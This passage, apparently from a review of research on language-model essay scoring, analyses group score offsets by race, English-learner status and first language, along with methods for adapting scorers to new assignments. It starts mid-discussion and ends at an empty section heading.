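The largest gap that Burleigh and colleagues found was between Black and Asian students, whose GPT-4o scores differed by 0.71 standard deviations. This gap is not by itself a measure of bias in the scorer. For any two groups,

machine gap = human gap + difference between the groups' offsets

The raters had also given Asian students higher scores than Black students, so the difference in offsets could be close to zero. The gap in the raters' scores may reflect real differences in essay quality, which unequal schooling could produce, or a bias that the raters share. The raters had received anti-bias training, but that does not rule out a shared bias.

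A small gap between groups' machine scores doesn't prove that the scorer is fair. A scorer that gave every essay a 3 would show no gap between any two groups, but it would be most unfair to the group that wrote best.

Researchers can account for gaps between groups in human scores by comparing students who received the same human score. Kwako and Ormerod, who work for Cambium, the contractor for the Texas tests, did this with a scorer they built by fine-tuning XLNet, a 2019 language model, on PERSUADE essays. They tested it on 10,356 others, and it matched human scores well by the usual measures, with a QWK of 0.864 and an SMD of −0.01. But among students with the same human score, it placed Black students 0.07 standard deviations below white students, and girls 0.06 above boys. Human scores were also lower for Black students than for white students and higher for girls than for boys, so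 Kwako and Ormerod conclude that the scorer slightly magnified the existing gaps. The estimate for English learners was larger, at −0.10, but not statistically significant.

The matching itself probably accounts for some of this. Take a Black student and a white student who both received a 4. Every human score includes some luck, and because Black students' average is lower, the Black student's 4 is slightly more likely to have been a lucky one. A scorer that measured quality perfectly would therefore give Black students with a human score of 4 a little less on average. If r is the reliability of the human scores and the raters are unbiased, then

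expected difference = (1 − r) × gap between the groups' human means

Human raters gave Black students in PERSUADE a mean score of 3.12 and white students a mean of 3.42. The reliability of the human scores is about 0.75 for one rater and about 0.85 for the average of two. From these figures, the expected difference between Black and white students is 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations, and Kwako and Ormerod found 0.07. The expected difference is 0.03 to 0.06 for gender, where they found 0.06, and 0.09 to 0.16 for English learners, where they found 0.10. The scorer may therefore have added little or nothing to the gaps in the human scores.

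The calculation does not explain the result for Asian students, whose automated scores were 0.07 standard deviations above those of white students with the same human score. Asian students had a slightly lower mean human score than white students, so matching should have made their automated scores very slightly lower by comparison. Kwako and Ormerod do not report this difference as significant, but other trained scorers err in the same direction.

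### Guessing the writer's background

A scorer might pick up a student's background from the essay. To test this, Kwako and Ormerod trained a simple model to predict each student's group from the internal features XLNet used for scoring. Most predictions were weak. The exception was English-learner status on an assignment about distance learning, which the model predicted with a kappa of 0.75 (on the same scale as QWK). Kwako and Ormerod point out that the scorer may not have used this information for scoring.

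Race seems harder to infer. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, trained a small model to guess race from PERSUADE essays. It was right 52.5% of the time, compared with about 44% for always answering "white". They also showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o sets of five essays, each set by students from one group. GPT-4 tended to guess Asian and GPT-4o white, whichever group had written the essays.

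Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested whether a model's guesses about a writer's demographics are associated with errors in its scoring. They gave GPT-4o 5,592 PERSUADE essays written for six assignments. In separate sessions, it guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, guessed the writer's gender, and scored the essay. It could answer "uncertain" to either question about the writer, and did so for about 92% of essays when asked about gender but only about 1% when asked about language.

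GPT-4o correctly guessed whether a writer was a native speaker 82% of the time on average. Always answering "native" would have averaged 92% across the six assignments, because about 90% of the writers were native speakers. GPT-4o beat that strategy only on distance learning, the assignment where XLNet's features had also been informative. A quarter of the writers there were non-native speakers, and GPT-4o was right 86% of the time.

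When GPT-4o had correctly predicted a writer's language background, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.21 points more for non-native writers than for native writers. When it had predicted wrongly or answered "uncertain", its errors were 0.04 points smaller on average for non-native writers. Gender made little difference.

GPT-4o may score essays that read as non-native less accurately, whoever wrote them. The non-native writers it identified correctly are those whose essays read that way, and the native writers it misidentified are mostly those whose essays do too. This would explain why Yang and colleagues found larger errors for non-native writers in the first comparison and for native writers in the second. It is a simpler explanation than GPT-4o recognising non-native writers and then treating them worse, and the scoring took place in a separate session, where the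 model did not have its earlier guess. Less accurate scoring of these essays would still harm non-native writers, who write more of them, but hiding the writer's identity would not help.

### English learners

Only three of the 65 studies reviewed in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) focused on elementary schools. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) examines 541 essays by third- and fourth-graders in one US district. About 40% of the writers were English learners. The study compared three language models with the current version of Project Essay Grade (PEG), which combines more than 800 text features with deep learning. The language models received the rubric, five scored essays and a description of the age group.

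| Scorer | QWK, English learners | QWK, other students | Extra error for English learners | Variation explained by English-learner status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.69 | 0.80 | +0.69 points* | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 | −0.21 points | 1.0%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 | −0.35 points | 1.6%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 | −0.24 points | 0.9%* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The fourth column compares the average distance between machine and human scores in the two groups, on a scale from 6 to 30. The last column shows how much more of the scoring error English-learner status explains after accounting for the human score.

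PEG made larger errors for English learners, but being an English learner explained little of the error once Huang and Wilson accounted for human scores. PEG may be less accurate at the score levels where English learners are common. The language models' errors were about the same size for both groups, but the models still scored English learners slightly differently from other students with the same human score. As with matching, chance variation in the human scores can produce differences this small.

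If a district replaced PEG with GPT-4o, the gap in scoring accuracy between English learners and other students would narrow, but only because accuracy would fall more for the other students. English learners would not benefit, since GPT-4o agreed with the human raters on their essays slightly less well than PEG did.

Scoring grammar too harshly is a more obvious risk for these students. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* measured whether open models scored essays too high or too low. On ASAP 2.0, with the full rubric, all five models scored below the raters, by between 0.05 points (Llama 3.1 70B) and 1.11 points (OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B). The study also used ELLIPSE, a collection of 6,482 essays by English learners with separate scores from 1 to 5 for different aspects of writing. When the prompt only named these aspects, Llama 3.1 70B scored about one point too low on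 grammar and on conventions such as punctuation, but only 0.12 points too low on cohesion. Adding the full descriptions lowered its cohesion scores and barely changed the other two.

The paper suggests that the models may score learners against a native speaker's standard, while human raters adjust their expectations. Because everyone in ELLIPSE is an English learner, the result shows that the models score more harshly than human raters, but it cannot show whether they are harsher on English learners than on other students.

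The paper recommends estimating the average error from a small set of human-rated essays and correcting for it. On ELLIPSE, five essays were usually enough to detect the direction of the error. But in a mixed class, a single correction would leave any difference in average error between groups unchanged. Separate corrections for English learners and other students could remove that difference, but then identical essays from the two groups would receive different scores.

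### Evidence on newer models

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the ETS result is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have been slow to test newer models. In the review by Li and colleagues, which covers studies up to August 2025, GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the 65 studies and GPT-3.5 in 22. Huang and Wilson tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but compared only English learners with other students, and the study of open models did not report results by race. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) found offsets between first-language groups on the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, but those writers are not American schoolchildren.

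None of these studies shows whether the offset against Asian American students persists in current models. Anyone with access to a current model could repeat the ETS test, since PERSUADE is public and includes students' race. But newer models may have been trained on PERSUADE essays and their scores, so unpublished essays like the Learning Agency's would make a more trustworthy test.

### Dialect in model training

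Dialect could also affect scores. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) investigates where a disadvantage for some dialects enters a language model, mainly by comparing standard American English with African American Vernacular English (AAVE). It uses pairs of texts with the same meaning in different dialects, so any difference in the model's behaviour should come from the wording.

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common spellings tend to need fewer tokens, so "building" may be one token and "buildin'" three. AAVE texts needed on average 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard versions. But tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because when Yang made nine models process the texts character by character, the gap in accuracy between dialects widened for five and narrowed for four.

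In the next stage, pre-training, each text slightly changes the model's internal numbers. Yang calculated the changes that the standard and AAVE versions of the same problem would cause. These changes were less alike than those from two unrelated texts in standard English. This suggests that what a model learns from a text in one dialect may carry over poorly to the other.

Developers then often use a reward model, a second model that rates answers so that training can favour the better ones. The reward models in the study rated individual words found only in AAVE above those found only in standard English, but in full passages they penalised AAVE by amounts that varied with the task and the model. The finished models, including GPT-5.5, still did worse on reasoning problems written in AAVE.

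Yang tested the models on tweets, passages that software had converted into other dialects, and reasoning problems. The tests included no student essays and no grading. School essays probably contain fewer dialect features than tweets, which would fit with how hard it was to guess race from PERSUADE essays.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changes in writing style sharply lowered the grades that two models gave to essays but hardly affected their grades for programming. Many essay rubrics assess style, though, so a lower grade is not always a mistake. A teacher might reasonably mark down dialect in a formal letter but welcome it in a personal narrative.

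### Adding generated essays

ETS researchers have tried to reduce group offsets in trained scorers by adding essays written by language models to the training data. They hoped these essays would fill gaps, for example where a group is small or few students reach the top score. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate scorer for each of seven PERSUADE assignments, first on student essays alone and then with added essays that GPT-4 or GPT-4o had written for every score level.

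When trained on student essays alone, the scorers rated Asian and Pacific Islander students more favourably than human raters did. On an assignment about driverless cars, adding generated essays cut the gap between standardised machine and human scores for this group from more than 0.2 to around 0.1. The gap also fell on the other six assignments, so chance is a less likely explanation. But each test set included only 15 to 43 of these students. With 30 students and a correlation of 0.8 between human and machine scores, the standard error of such a gap is about 0.12, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

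The generated essays also differed from student work. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for essays at particular score levels, then graded them with the scorers trained only on student essays. The grades agreed poorly with the requested levels (QWK between 0.29 and 0.69). On an assignment about a cowboy who goes to sea, adding GPT-4o's essays reduced agreement with the human raters from 0.765 to 0.610.

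Badola and colleagues targeted the smaller groups more directly. They trained one scorer on 10,875 student essays from the same seven assignments. They showed GPT-4 or GPT-4o five essays by students from one group and asked it to guess the writers' race and write new essays in a similar style. They added new essays only for groups other than white students, and tested the essays written after a correct guess separately from those written after a wrong one. The table shows the SMD for each group, where a positive number means the scorer was more generous than the raters. The last row is a simple calculation included for comparison and was not part of their experiment.

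| Training data | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays only | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| With GPT-4 essays, correct guess | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| With GPT-4 essays, wrong guess | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| With GPT-4o essays, correct guess | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
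| With GPT-4o essays, wrong guess | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Student essays only, minus 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

Badola and colleagues interpret the lower numbers as a reduction in bias. However, the original scorer overrated all groups by almost the same amount, and the generated essays reduced this shared overrating, even for white students, for whom no essays had been added. The differences between groups did not shrink with any of the four sets of generated essays, and they roughly doubled with GPT-4o's. Subtracting 0.15 standard deviations from every original score would have brought each group's average to within 0.02 of its average from human scorers.

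## A TOEFL essay scorer tested on eleven first languages

American school data usually record whether a student is an English learner but not which language she speaks at home, so Korean and Spanish speakers end up in one group. TOEFL essays allow a finer comparison because ETS records each test-taker's first language. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, John Maurice Gayed of Waseda University used 12,100 TOEFL essays to test one scorer. It stayed accurate on new assignments, but it gave speakers of European languages higher scores than speakers of East Asian languages whose essays human raters had placed in the same band.

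### The scorer and the essays

Gayed fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, on 480 TOEFL essays from two assignments. One assignment asked whether cooperating well matters more now than in the past, and the other asked whether students should choose subjects that interest them over subjects that prepare them for a career. The fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Gayed gave the model the TOEFL rubric, the assignment and the text of each essay, and trained it to reply with only a score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. In earlier work with the same two assignments, a version trained on 120 essays had reached a QWK of 0.828 on 360 others.

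Gayed then applied the model, without further changes, to TOEFL11, a public collection of 1,100 essays from speakers of each of eleven languages, written in 2006 and 2007 for eight assignments. Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues, who describe the collection in *TOEFL11* (2013), built it mainly for research on software that guesses a writer's first language. They spread each language across the assignments as evenly as they could, so that such software could not succeed by recognising topics, but they did not even out the quality of the essays.

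At least two trained people scored every essay from 1 to 5, and ETS normally averaged their scores. ETS had not yet begun to use its automated scorer on the TOEFL, so no machine affected these ratings. The public collection gives the averaged scores only as three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5).

### Eight new assignments

The model placed 77.8% of the essays in the same band as the human raters, and only two essays were off by two bands. QWK was 0.702 overall and ranged from 0.677 on an assignment about taking risks to 0.730 on one about whether there will be fewer cars in 20 years. The assignment had no significant effect on the share of essays in the right band (p = .29). The model did no better on the two assignments close in theme to the training ones than on the other six. Gayed did not use domain adaptation methods, which adjust a model trained in one domain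 to work in another.

The transfer was fairly easy, though, because all ten assignments came from the same test, asked whether the writer agreed with a statement, and used the same rubric. ETS had found something similar with its own scorer, e-rater. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) includes a comparison on 26 TOEFL assignments. A single model for all 26 correlated at 0.76 with a human rater's scores, while separate models for each assignment correlated at 0.77. Two human raters' scores correlated at only 0.70 with each other.

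The steady overall accuracy also obscures some differences in how harshly the model scored different assignments. On one about travelling with a tour guide, it correctly classified only 63.4% of the high essays, compared with 73.0% across all assignments, but 89.5% of the medium essays, compared with 84.9%. Harsher scoring would produce both results, which nearly cancel out in the overall accuracy.

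The writers' first languages explain part of this. Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers wrote 44% of the essays about tour guides but 27% of the whole collection. The model recognised fewer of their high-band essays on every measure Gayed reports. If each language had kept its usual accuracy in the high band, the mix of languages alone would have lowered the figure for this assignment from 73% to about 69%.

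### Why the bands matter

Human raters placed 61.2% of German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17.1% of Japanese speakers'. They rated 26.9% of Arabic speakers' essays low, compared with 1.4% of German speakers'. The model's accuracy was 57.6% for low essays, 84.9% for medium and 73.0% for high. Even a scorer that did not use first language would therefore be more accurate for some groups than for others.

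German had the lowest QWK of the eleven languages, 0.531, while Turkish had the highest, 0.706. This looks like a serious failure on German speakers' essays, but the model put 76.5% of them in the right band, not far below the 79.8% for Turkish speakers. Since none of the errors in either group was larger than one band, the formula for QWK simplifies to

QWK = 1 − (share of essays in the wrong band) / (expected squared distance)

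The expected squared distance between randomly paired scores is about 0.69 for Turkish speakers but only about 0.50 for German speakers, because nearly all the German speakers' essays are scored medium or high and even random pairs often match. Each error therefore lowers QWK more for German speakers. If their scores had been spread like the Turkish speakers', the same share of errors would have given them a QWK of about 0.66.

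The low QWK also does not show that the errors mostly helped German speakers. Gayed's accuracy figures imply that about 160 of their 259 misplaced essays were scored a band too high.

### European and East Asian languages

To compare essays of roughly equal quality, Gayed looked at the model's half-point scores within each human-rated band. Essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish averaged 0.21 points higher than those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean in the low band, 0.33 higher in the medium band and 0.30 higher in the high band. The first languages ranked in a similar order in all three bands, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.96.

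| First language | Rated high by humans | Essays in the fine-tuning data | Offset within bands (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | 26 | +0.55 |
| French | 41.8% | 23 | +0.32 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | 13 | +0.29 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | 52 | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | 9 | −0.01 |
| Italian | 28.5% | 5 | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | 7 | −0.10 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | 83 | −0.23 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | 30 | −0.24 |
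| Japanese | 17.1% | 50 | −0.34 |
| Korean | 23.0% | 56 | −0.34 |

The offset is visible in the low band, where the model tended to score essays higher than human raters did, but less often for East Asian-language speakers. Human raters put 321 essays by European-language speakers in this band. The model kept 155 of them there (48.3%) and moved 164 up to medium and two up to high. Of the 500 low essays by East Asian-language speakers, it kept 330 (66.0%) and moved 170 up to medium.

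The model was more accurate on the East Asian essays here, but the same tendency made it less accurate on them in the high band. It recognised 85.6% of German speakers' high essays but only 51.6% of Japanese speakers', so nearly half of the strongest Japanese writers would have dropped to medium.

French speakers wrote the two essays that jumped from low to high, and both essays stop mid-sentence in the public collection. Gayed found the writing competent up to that point, and suggests that the raters may have seen a different text or penalised unfinished work.

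### Testing the fine-tuning data

The uneven mix of languages in the 480 fine-tuning essays could explain the offsets. Gayed correlated the number of essays from each language with that language's offset and found r = −0.43 (p = .183). If a larger share of the training data had raised a group's scores, the correlation would have been positive. But with only eleven languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a real effect.

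The results for individual languages are more convincing. Korean and Spanish had almost the same number of essays, 56 and 52, but their offsets were in opposite directions. Chinese had the most essays and still had a negative offset. Italian, Turkish and Telugu had offsets close to zero, even though they had fewer than ten essays each.

These comparisons use the number of essays, not their ratings. If most of the 83 essays by Chinese speakers had low ratings, the model could have learned to associate features of their English with low scores, and the number of essays would not show it.

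They also do not test the effect of Gemma's pre-training, which could have led the model to rate some kinds of learner English higher than others. Running the original Gemma on the same 12,100 essays would help show whether the offset was there before fine-tuning.

Pre-training could also have included the test essays. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data to researchers, has licensed them since June 2014 as the *ETS Corpus of Non-Native Written English*. Gayed separated training and test assignments only for the fine-tuning.

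### Better essays or first-language features?

Gayed thinks two explanations may each be partly right. The first is that the European-language speakers' essays really were better within each band. The high band covers scores from 4 to 5, and a group with many strong writers probably has more essays near the top of it. The second is that the model responds in ways that don't match the rubric to features that come from a writer's first language, such as typical errors or ways of organising an argument.

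The table gives some support to the idea of hidden quality differences. The correlation between a language's offset and its share of high essays is 0.94, as one would expect if stronger groups wrote better essays within each band. Luck in the human ratings would strengthen this pattern, for the same reason that it complicated Kwako and Ormerod's comparison of students with matching scores. But speakers of languages related to English may both write better English and make errors that the model penalizes less, so the correlation doesn't establish that the hidden differences exist.

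A rough calculation suggests how much coarse bands and luck could together explain. It assumes that essay quality follows a bell curve within each language group and that two raters' scores correlate at 0.70, as ETS found on the TOEFL. The last column shows the gap that would remain between European and East Asian languages even if a scorer measured quality perfectly.

| Human-rated band | Gap in Gemma's scores | Gap expected from a perfect scorer |
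|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.28 |

On these assumptions, real differences in quality could account for nearly all of the gap in the high band, about half in the medium band, and very little in the low band. The bell curve is least reliable at the extremes, so the figures for the low and high bands could be fairly inaccurate.

Comparing Italian and Korean speakers depends less on such assumptions, because human raters scored the two groups fairly similarly. They rated about 15% of each group's essays as low, and 28% of the Italian speakers' essays and 23% of the Korean speakers' as high. Yet the model rated 74.0% of the Korean speakers' low essays as low, compared with only 53.7% of the Italian speakers'. A small difference in overall standard seems unlikely to explain that gap.

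Another approach is to count the errors in each direction, which doesn't require matching essays by band. Gayed does not give these counts by language, but one can derive approximate counts from the accuracy and QWK figures. Of the 4,400 essays by European-language speakers, the model scored roughly 580 above the human raters' band and 450 below it. Of the 3,300 essays by East Asian-language speakers, it scored roughly 260 above and 430 below. Under the same assumptions as before, a perfect scorer would show only about a sixth of this difference between the groups. So the model's departures from the human raters probably do depend on first language, though by less than the gaps of 0.2 to 0.3 points suggest.

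Gayed cites a similar result for German speakers from Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 TOEFL11 essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. The model gave all four groups higher scores than the human raters did, and the gap was largest for German speakers (SMD +0.29). This makes a cause specific to Gemma less likely, but it does not show that the models were wrong, since both comparisons rely on the same human ratings.

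The original half-point averages would help most, but ETS has not made them public. With them, researchers could compare essays that received exactly 4.0 from the human raters. If the gap between languages vanished, coarse bands would explain it. If it remained, the case that the scorer responds to first-language features would be stronger. Gayed suggests instead having new raters score a sample of the essays, which would also reduce the effect of chance. Neither approach would reveal a bias that all the raters share, but the test-takers' results on the TOEFL's reading, listening and speaking sections might.

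### The earlier record of e-rater

ETS has known for decades that automated scores can depart from human ratings by different amounts for different language groups. *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* (Burstein and Chodorow, 1999) tested an early version of e-rater on about 1,100 essays from two assignments. On a six-point scale, e-rater scored Spanish speakers 0.26 and 0.38 points below the human raters on the two assignments, Arabic speakers about 0.15 below, and Chinese speakers 0.03 and 0.12 above. About three-quarters of the essays used to train it came from non-native speakers, so a lack of such writing in the training data doesn't easily explain the differences.

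Later versions of e-rater scored some Asian test-takers much more generously. According to The Hechinger Report, research published in 2012 found that e-rater tended to inflate TOEFL scores for students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Wendler and Bridgeman report that on the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, e-rater scored some essays from China as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did. Gemma's offset was in the opposite direction, so the direction of one scorer's error doesn't reliably predict the direction of another's.

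First language cannot fully explain the GRE result. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) found the large difference for mainland China but not for Taiwan, where test-takers share the same language. Test preparation might explain why the two differ. The Hechinger Report mentions that some students may have memorised well-structured paragraphs, which human raters would recognise as off topic. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) also warned that long memorised passages might raise automated scores. Gayed's figure for Chinese speakers could hide a similar difference between countries, because TOEFL11 groups writers by language.

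ETS dealt with the problem on the GRE by using e-rater only as a check. If e-rater's score was within half a point of the human rater's, ETS kept the human score. Otherwise a second person read the essay, and ETS averaged the two human scores. On the TOEFL, as Zhang described it in 2013, e-rater's score counted towards the final result alongside human ratings.

ETS also looked for a cause in how people score. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, while e-rater added up weighted features. A rater might, for example, give no more than a 3 to any essay that ignores the question, however fluent it is. In a weighted sum, good grammar and a rich vocabulary can make up for ignoring the question, which would favour any group whose preparation concentrated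 on grammar and vocabulary.

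## Essay scoring on new assignments and new rubrics

A scorer can also lose accuracy when the same students get different assignments. The TOEFL scorer in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* performed well on eight new assignments, but they all came from one test with one rubric. School assignments vary more. A class might write an argument about driverless cars one week and a story the next, and the teacher might grade the story by criteria the scorer was not trained on.

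### What a scorer learns from one assignment

Suppose developers train a scorer on essays about exploring Venus. Strong essays draw on the article the students have read, so they often contain words like "atmosphere" and "pressure", and the scorer can learn to reward those words. It will often score Venus essays correctly. Essays about the Electoral College contain neither word, so the scorer loses much of the basis for its scores.

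*Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2024) compared nine scoring methods, all now dated, on 20,626 PERSUADE essays from 12 assignments. Five methods were trained and tested on essays from the same assignment. The other four scored each assignment after training only on the other eleven. Agreement with human scores, measured by QWK, averaged about 0.77 for methods trained on the same assignment and 0.61 for those trained on other assignments. On one assignment, a neural network trained on the others reached only 0.09, while a version of BERT trained on that assignment reached 0.806.

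The two groups used different methods, so the gap may not be due only to the assignments being new. The closest to a direct comparison is between two versions of a support vector machine (SVM), an older statistical technique that works from features chosen by people. The full version used features tied to the assignment, including its word sequences and essay length, and averaged 0.733 on assignments it had trained on. The reduced version kept only features that apply to any assignment, such as grammatical errors and readability, and averaged 0.744 on assignments it had never seen. It had roughly 14 times as many training essays, which evidently made up for losing the assignment's vocabulary.

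Length can serve as a shortcut for scoring because a longer answer to a given question usually covers more of the rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) examined answers written by AI models and found a correlation of at least 0.60 between length and score within a question. But one model's answers were 2.3 times as long as another's and scored no better on average.

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, built a scorer that used only essay length. They took 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0 and used the human scores of 100 to decide how many words should earn each score. On the remaining essays, the scorer reached a QWK of 0.688. The best of 18 open-weight language models, which had the rubric but no scored essays, reached 0.604.

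When Rangel and Davalos fitted the length scorer to six assignments and applied it to a seventh, it still averaged 0.67, but it fell to 0.49 on an assignment about car-free cities, whose essays were the longest in the sample and earned only middling scores.

Differences in score range also make it harder to transfer a scorer to new assignments. The older ASAP collection, from a 2012 competition, has eight assignments with ranges as different as 0 to 3 and 0 to 60. A scorer trained only on scores up to 3 has not been trained to distinguish a 41 from a 47. Developers can convert every range to a scale from 0 to 1, but this assumes that a halfway mark means the same thing on every assignment.

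### Adversarial training

Domain adaptation methods aim to reduce these problems without human ratings for the new assignment. In adversarial training, one model learns to predict which assignment an essay came from, and the scorer learns to make that prediction difficult. This is meant to make the scorer discard clues to the topic and keep signs of quality.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Topic-aware Prompt-tuning for Cross-topic Automated Essay Scoring*, applied this idea to BERT. They left BERT's 110 million parameters unchanged and put 16 trainable vectors, which act like extra words, in front of each essay. Eight are common to all assignments and eight are specific to one. Training repeats four steps:

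1. BERT converts the vectors and the essay into a list of numbers. The scorer uses the list to predict the essay's scores and to place it in one of four levels, from poor to excellent.
2. A second model, the discriminator, uses the same list to guess whether the essay came from an old assignment or the new one.
3. Training adjusts the discriminator to guess better and the eight common vectors to make it guess worse, while keeping the scores for old essays close to the human ratings.
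4. Training then holds the common vectors fixed and adjusts the specific ones. Since the new essays have no ratings, each one gets the level that the scorer predicts for the essays most similar to it.

In the third step, the common vectors in effect minimise

scoring error − β × discriminator error

where β sets how much hiding the topic matters compared with scoring accurately.

The method needs the old essays, their human ratings, and unscored essays from the new assignment. The new assignments in this test had between 723 and 1,805 essays each, far more than one class produces. Someone must also retrain the model for every new assignment.

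Across the eight ASAP assignments, the adversarial part raised the average QWK over all the aspects of writing scored from 0.575 to 0.594. The largest gains were on the two narrative assignments, from 0.393 to 0.436 and from 0.511 to 0.565. On three other assignments, the adversarial part lowered QWK by 0.007 to 0.009.

Zhang and colleagues also found that hiding the topic slightly lowered accuracy on topic adherence, language and narrativity, and raised it on organisation, word choice and conventions. They conclude that hiding the topic helps with general writing skills and hurts where the topic matters. This is plausible, since a scorer needs information about the topic to assess whether an essay stays on it. But the pattern could also come from the assignments, because human raters scored the first three aspects only on the four assignments based on a reading, and the last three only on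 the other four.

The losses are also small enough to be due to chance. When Do, Park and colleagues (2025) trained similar scorers five times on the same collection for *Towards Prompt Generalization*, results for a single assignment typically had a standard deviation of about 0.02.

Their own method needs no essays from the new assignment. Software corrects each essay's grammar, and the scorer receives both the original and the corrected version, with the corrections marked. This information is useful on new assignments because grammatical errors mean much the same on any assignment. Combined with two earlier techniques, one of which uses the text of the assignment, the method averaged 0.597. Access to the new essays therefore gave the adversarial method no visible advantage.

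Adversarial training can make scoring less accurate when the new class is stronger or weaker than the old ones. If most of the new essays are excellent, the discriminator can identify them by their quality. The scorer can then make them harder to identify by discarding the signs of quality it needs to score essays.

### Merging models trained on different assignments

Adversarial training requires the old essays, which a school may not be allowed to share. The school may still be allowed to share a model trained on them, and Lee and colleagues designed a method that combines such models.

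They fine-tuned a separate copy of a language model on each old assignment. If θ₀ stands for the original model's parameters and θⱼ for those of the copy trained on assignment j, then τⱼ = θⱼ − θ₀ is the change that fine-tuning made. The merged model adds a weighted mixture of these changes to the original:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Each weight λ lies between 0 and 1, so an old assignment unlike the new one can receive a weight near zero. In an earlier pilot study, training on a well-chosen subset of assignments worked better than training on all of them.

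To choose the weights without human ratings, the method scores 64 essays from the new assignment with a trial mixture and calculates

f = −KL(p ‖ q) − H

Here p is the distribution of the predicted scores, and q is the distribution expected from human scores on the old assignments. The developers summarise those human scores before giving up the essays. KL measures how far p departs from q, and H is the model's average uncertainty about individual scores. A mixture therefore gets a high f when its scores are confident and their distribution is close to q. The method tries ten random mixtures, then 30 more chosen using earlier results, and keeps the one with the highest f.

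Lee and colleagues tested two small models on each ASAP assignment in turn, then tested models trained only on ASAP on eight PERSUADE assignments. The table shows average QWK.

| Test | Model | No fine-tuning | One model trained on all old essays | Plain average of the separate models | Merged with chosen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within ASAP | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.601 | 0.542 | 0.602 |
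| Within ASAP | Phi-4-mini | 0.267 | 0.587 | 0.503 | 0.629 |
| ASAP to PERSUADE | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.401 | 0.378 | 0.512 |
| ASAP to PERSUADE | Phi-4-mini | 0.342 | 0.453 | 0.502 | 0.483 |

Merging matched or beat training on all the old essays in every row, although the merging step never used those essays. The advantage was largest for Llama on the PERSUADE essays. For Phi-4-mini on the same essays, the plain average did slightly better than the searched weights.

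The method failed badly on the assignment scored from 0 to 60. Llama reached 0.484 without fine-tuning but only 0.152 after merging, presumably because the fine-tuned copies had learned other ranges. Lee and colleagues also warn that unless at least one old model gives sensible scores on the new assignment, the search can settle on scores that are confident, well spread and wrong. On one PERSUADE assignment, both merged models stayed below 0.20, while Phi-4-mini without fine-tuning reached 0.341.

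An unusual class would cause trouble here too. If most of its essays deserved top marks, a mixture that gave them those marks would get a lower f for departing from the familiar spread. Merging also requires models with the same architecture and the same starting point, a restriction that *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (2026) describes as common to all merging of parameters. A district that fine-tuned Llama therefore could not merge its scorer with a neighbour's version of Gemma.

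None of these averages reaches the conventional threshold of 0.70. Rangel and Davalos did better with a simpler method that requires no essays from the new assignment. They averaged the scores given by three recent language models, combined the average with essay length, and used human-scored essays from six assignments to convert the result to the 1-to-6 scale. On the seventh assignment, QWK averaged 0.74. But the seven assignments shared a rubric and score range, which made the task easier than in ASAP.

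The strongest models may need no adaptation on such assignments. Claude Fable 5.1, given only the rubric, reached 0.748 in the same study. That figure comes from only 50 essays, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.85, and the model's training data may have included some of these public essays.

### Why a changed rubric is harder

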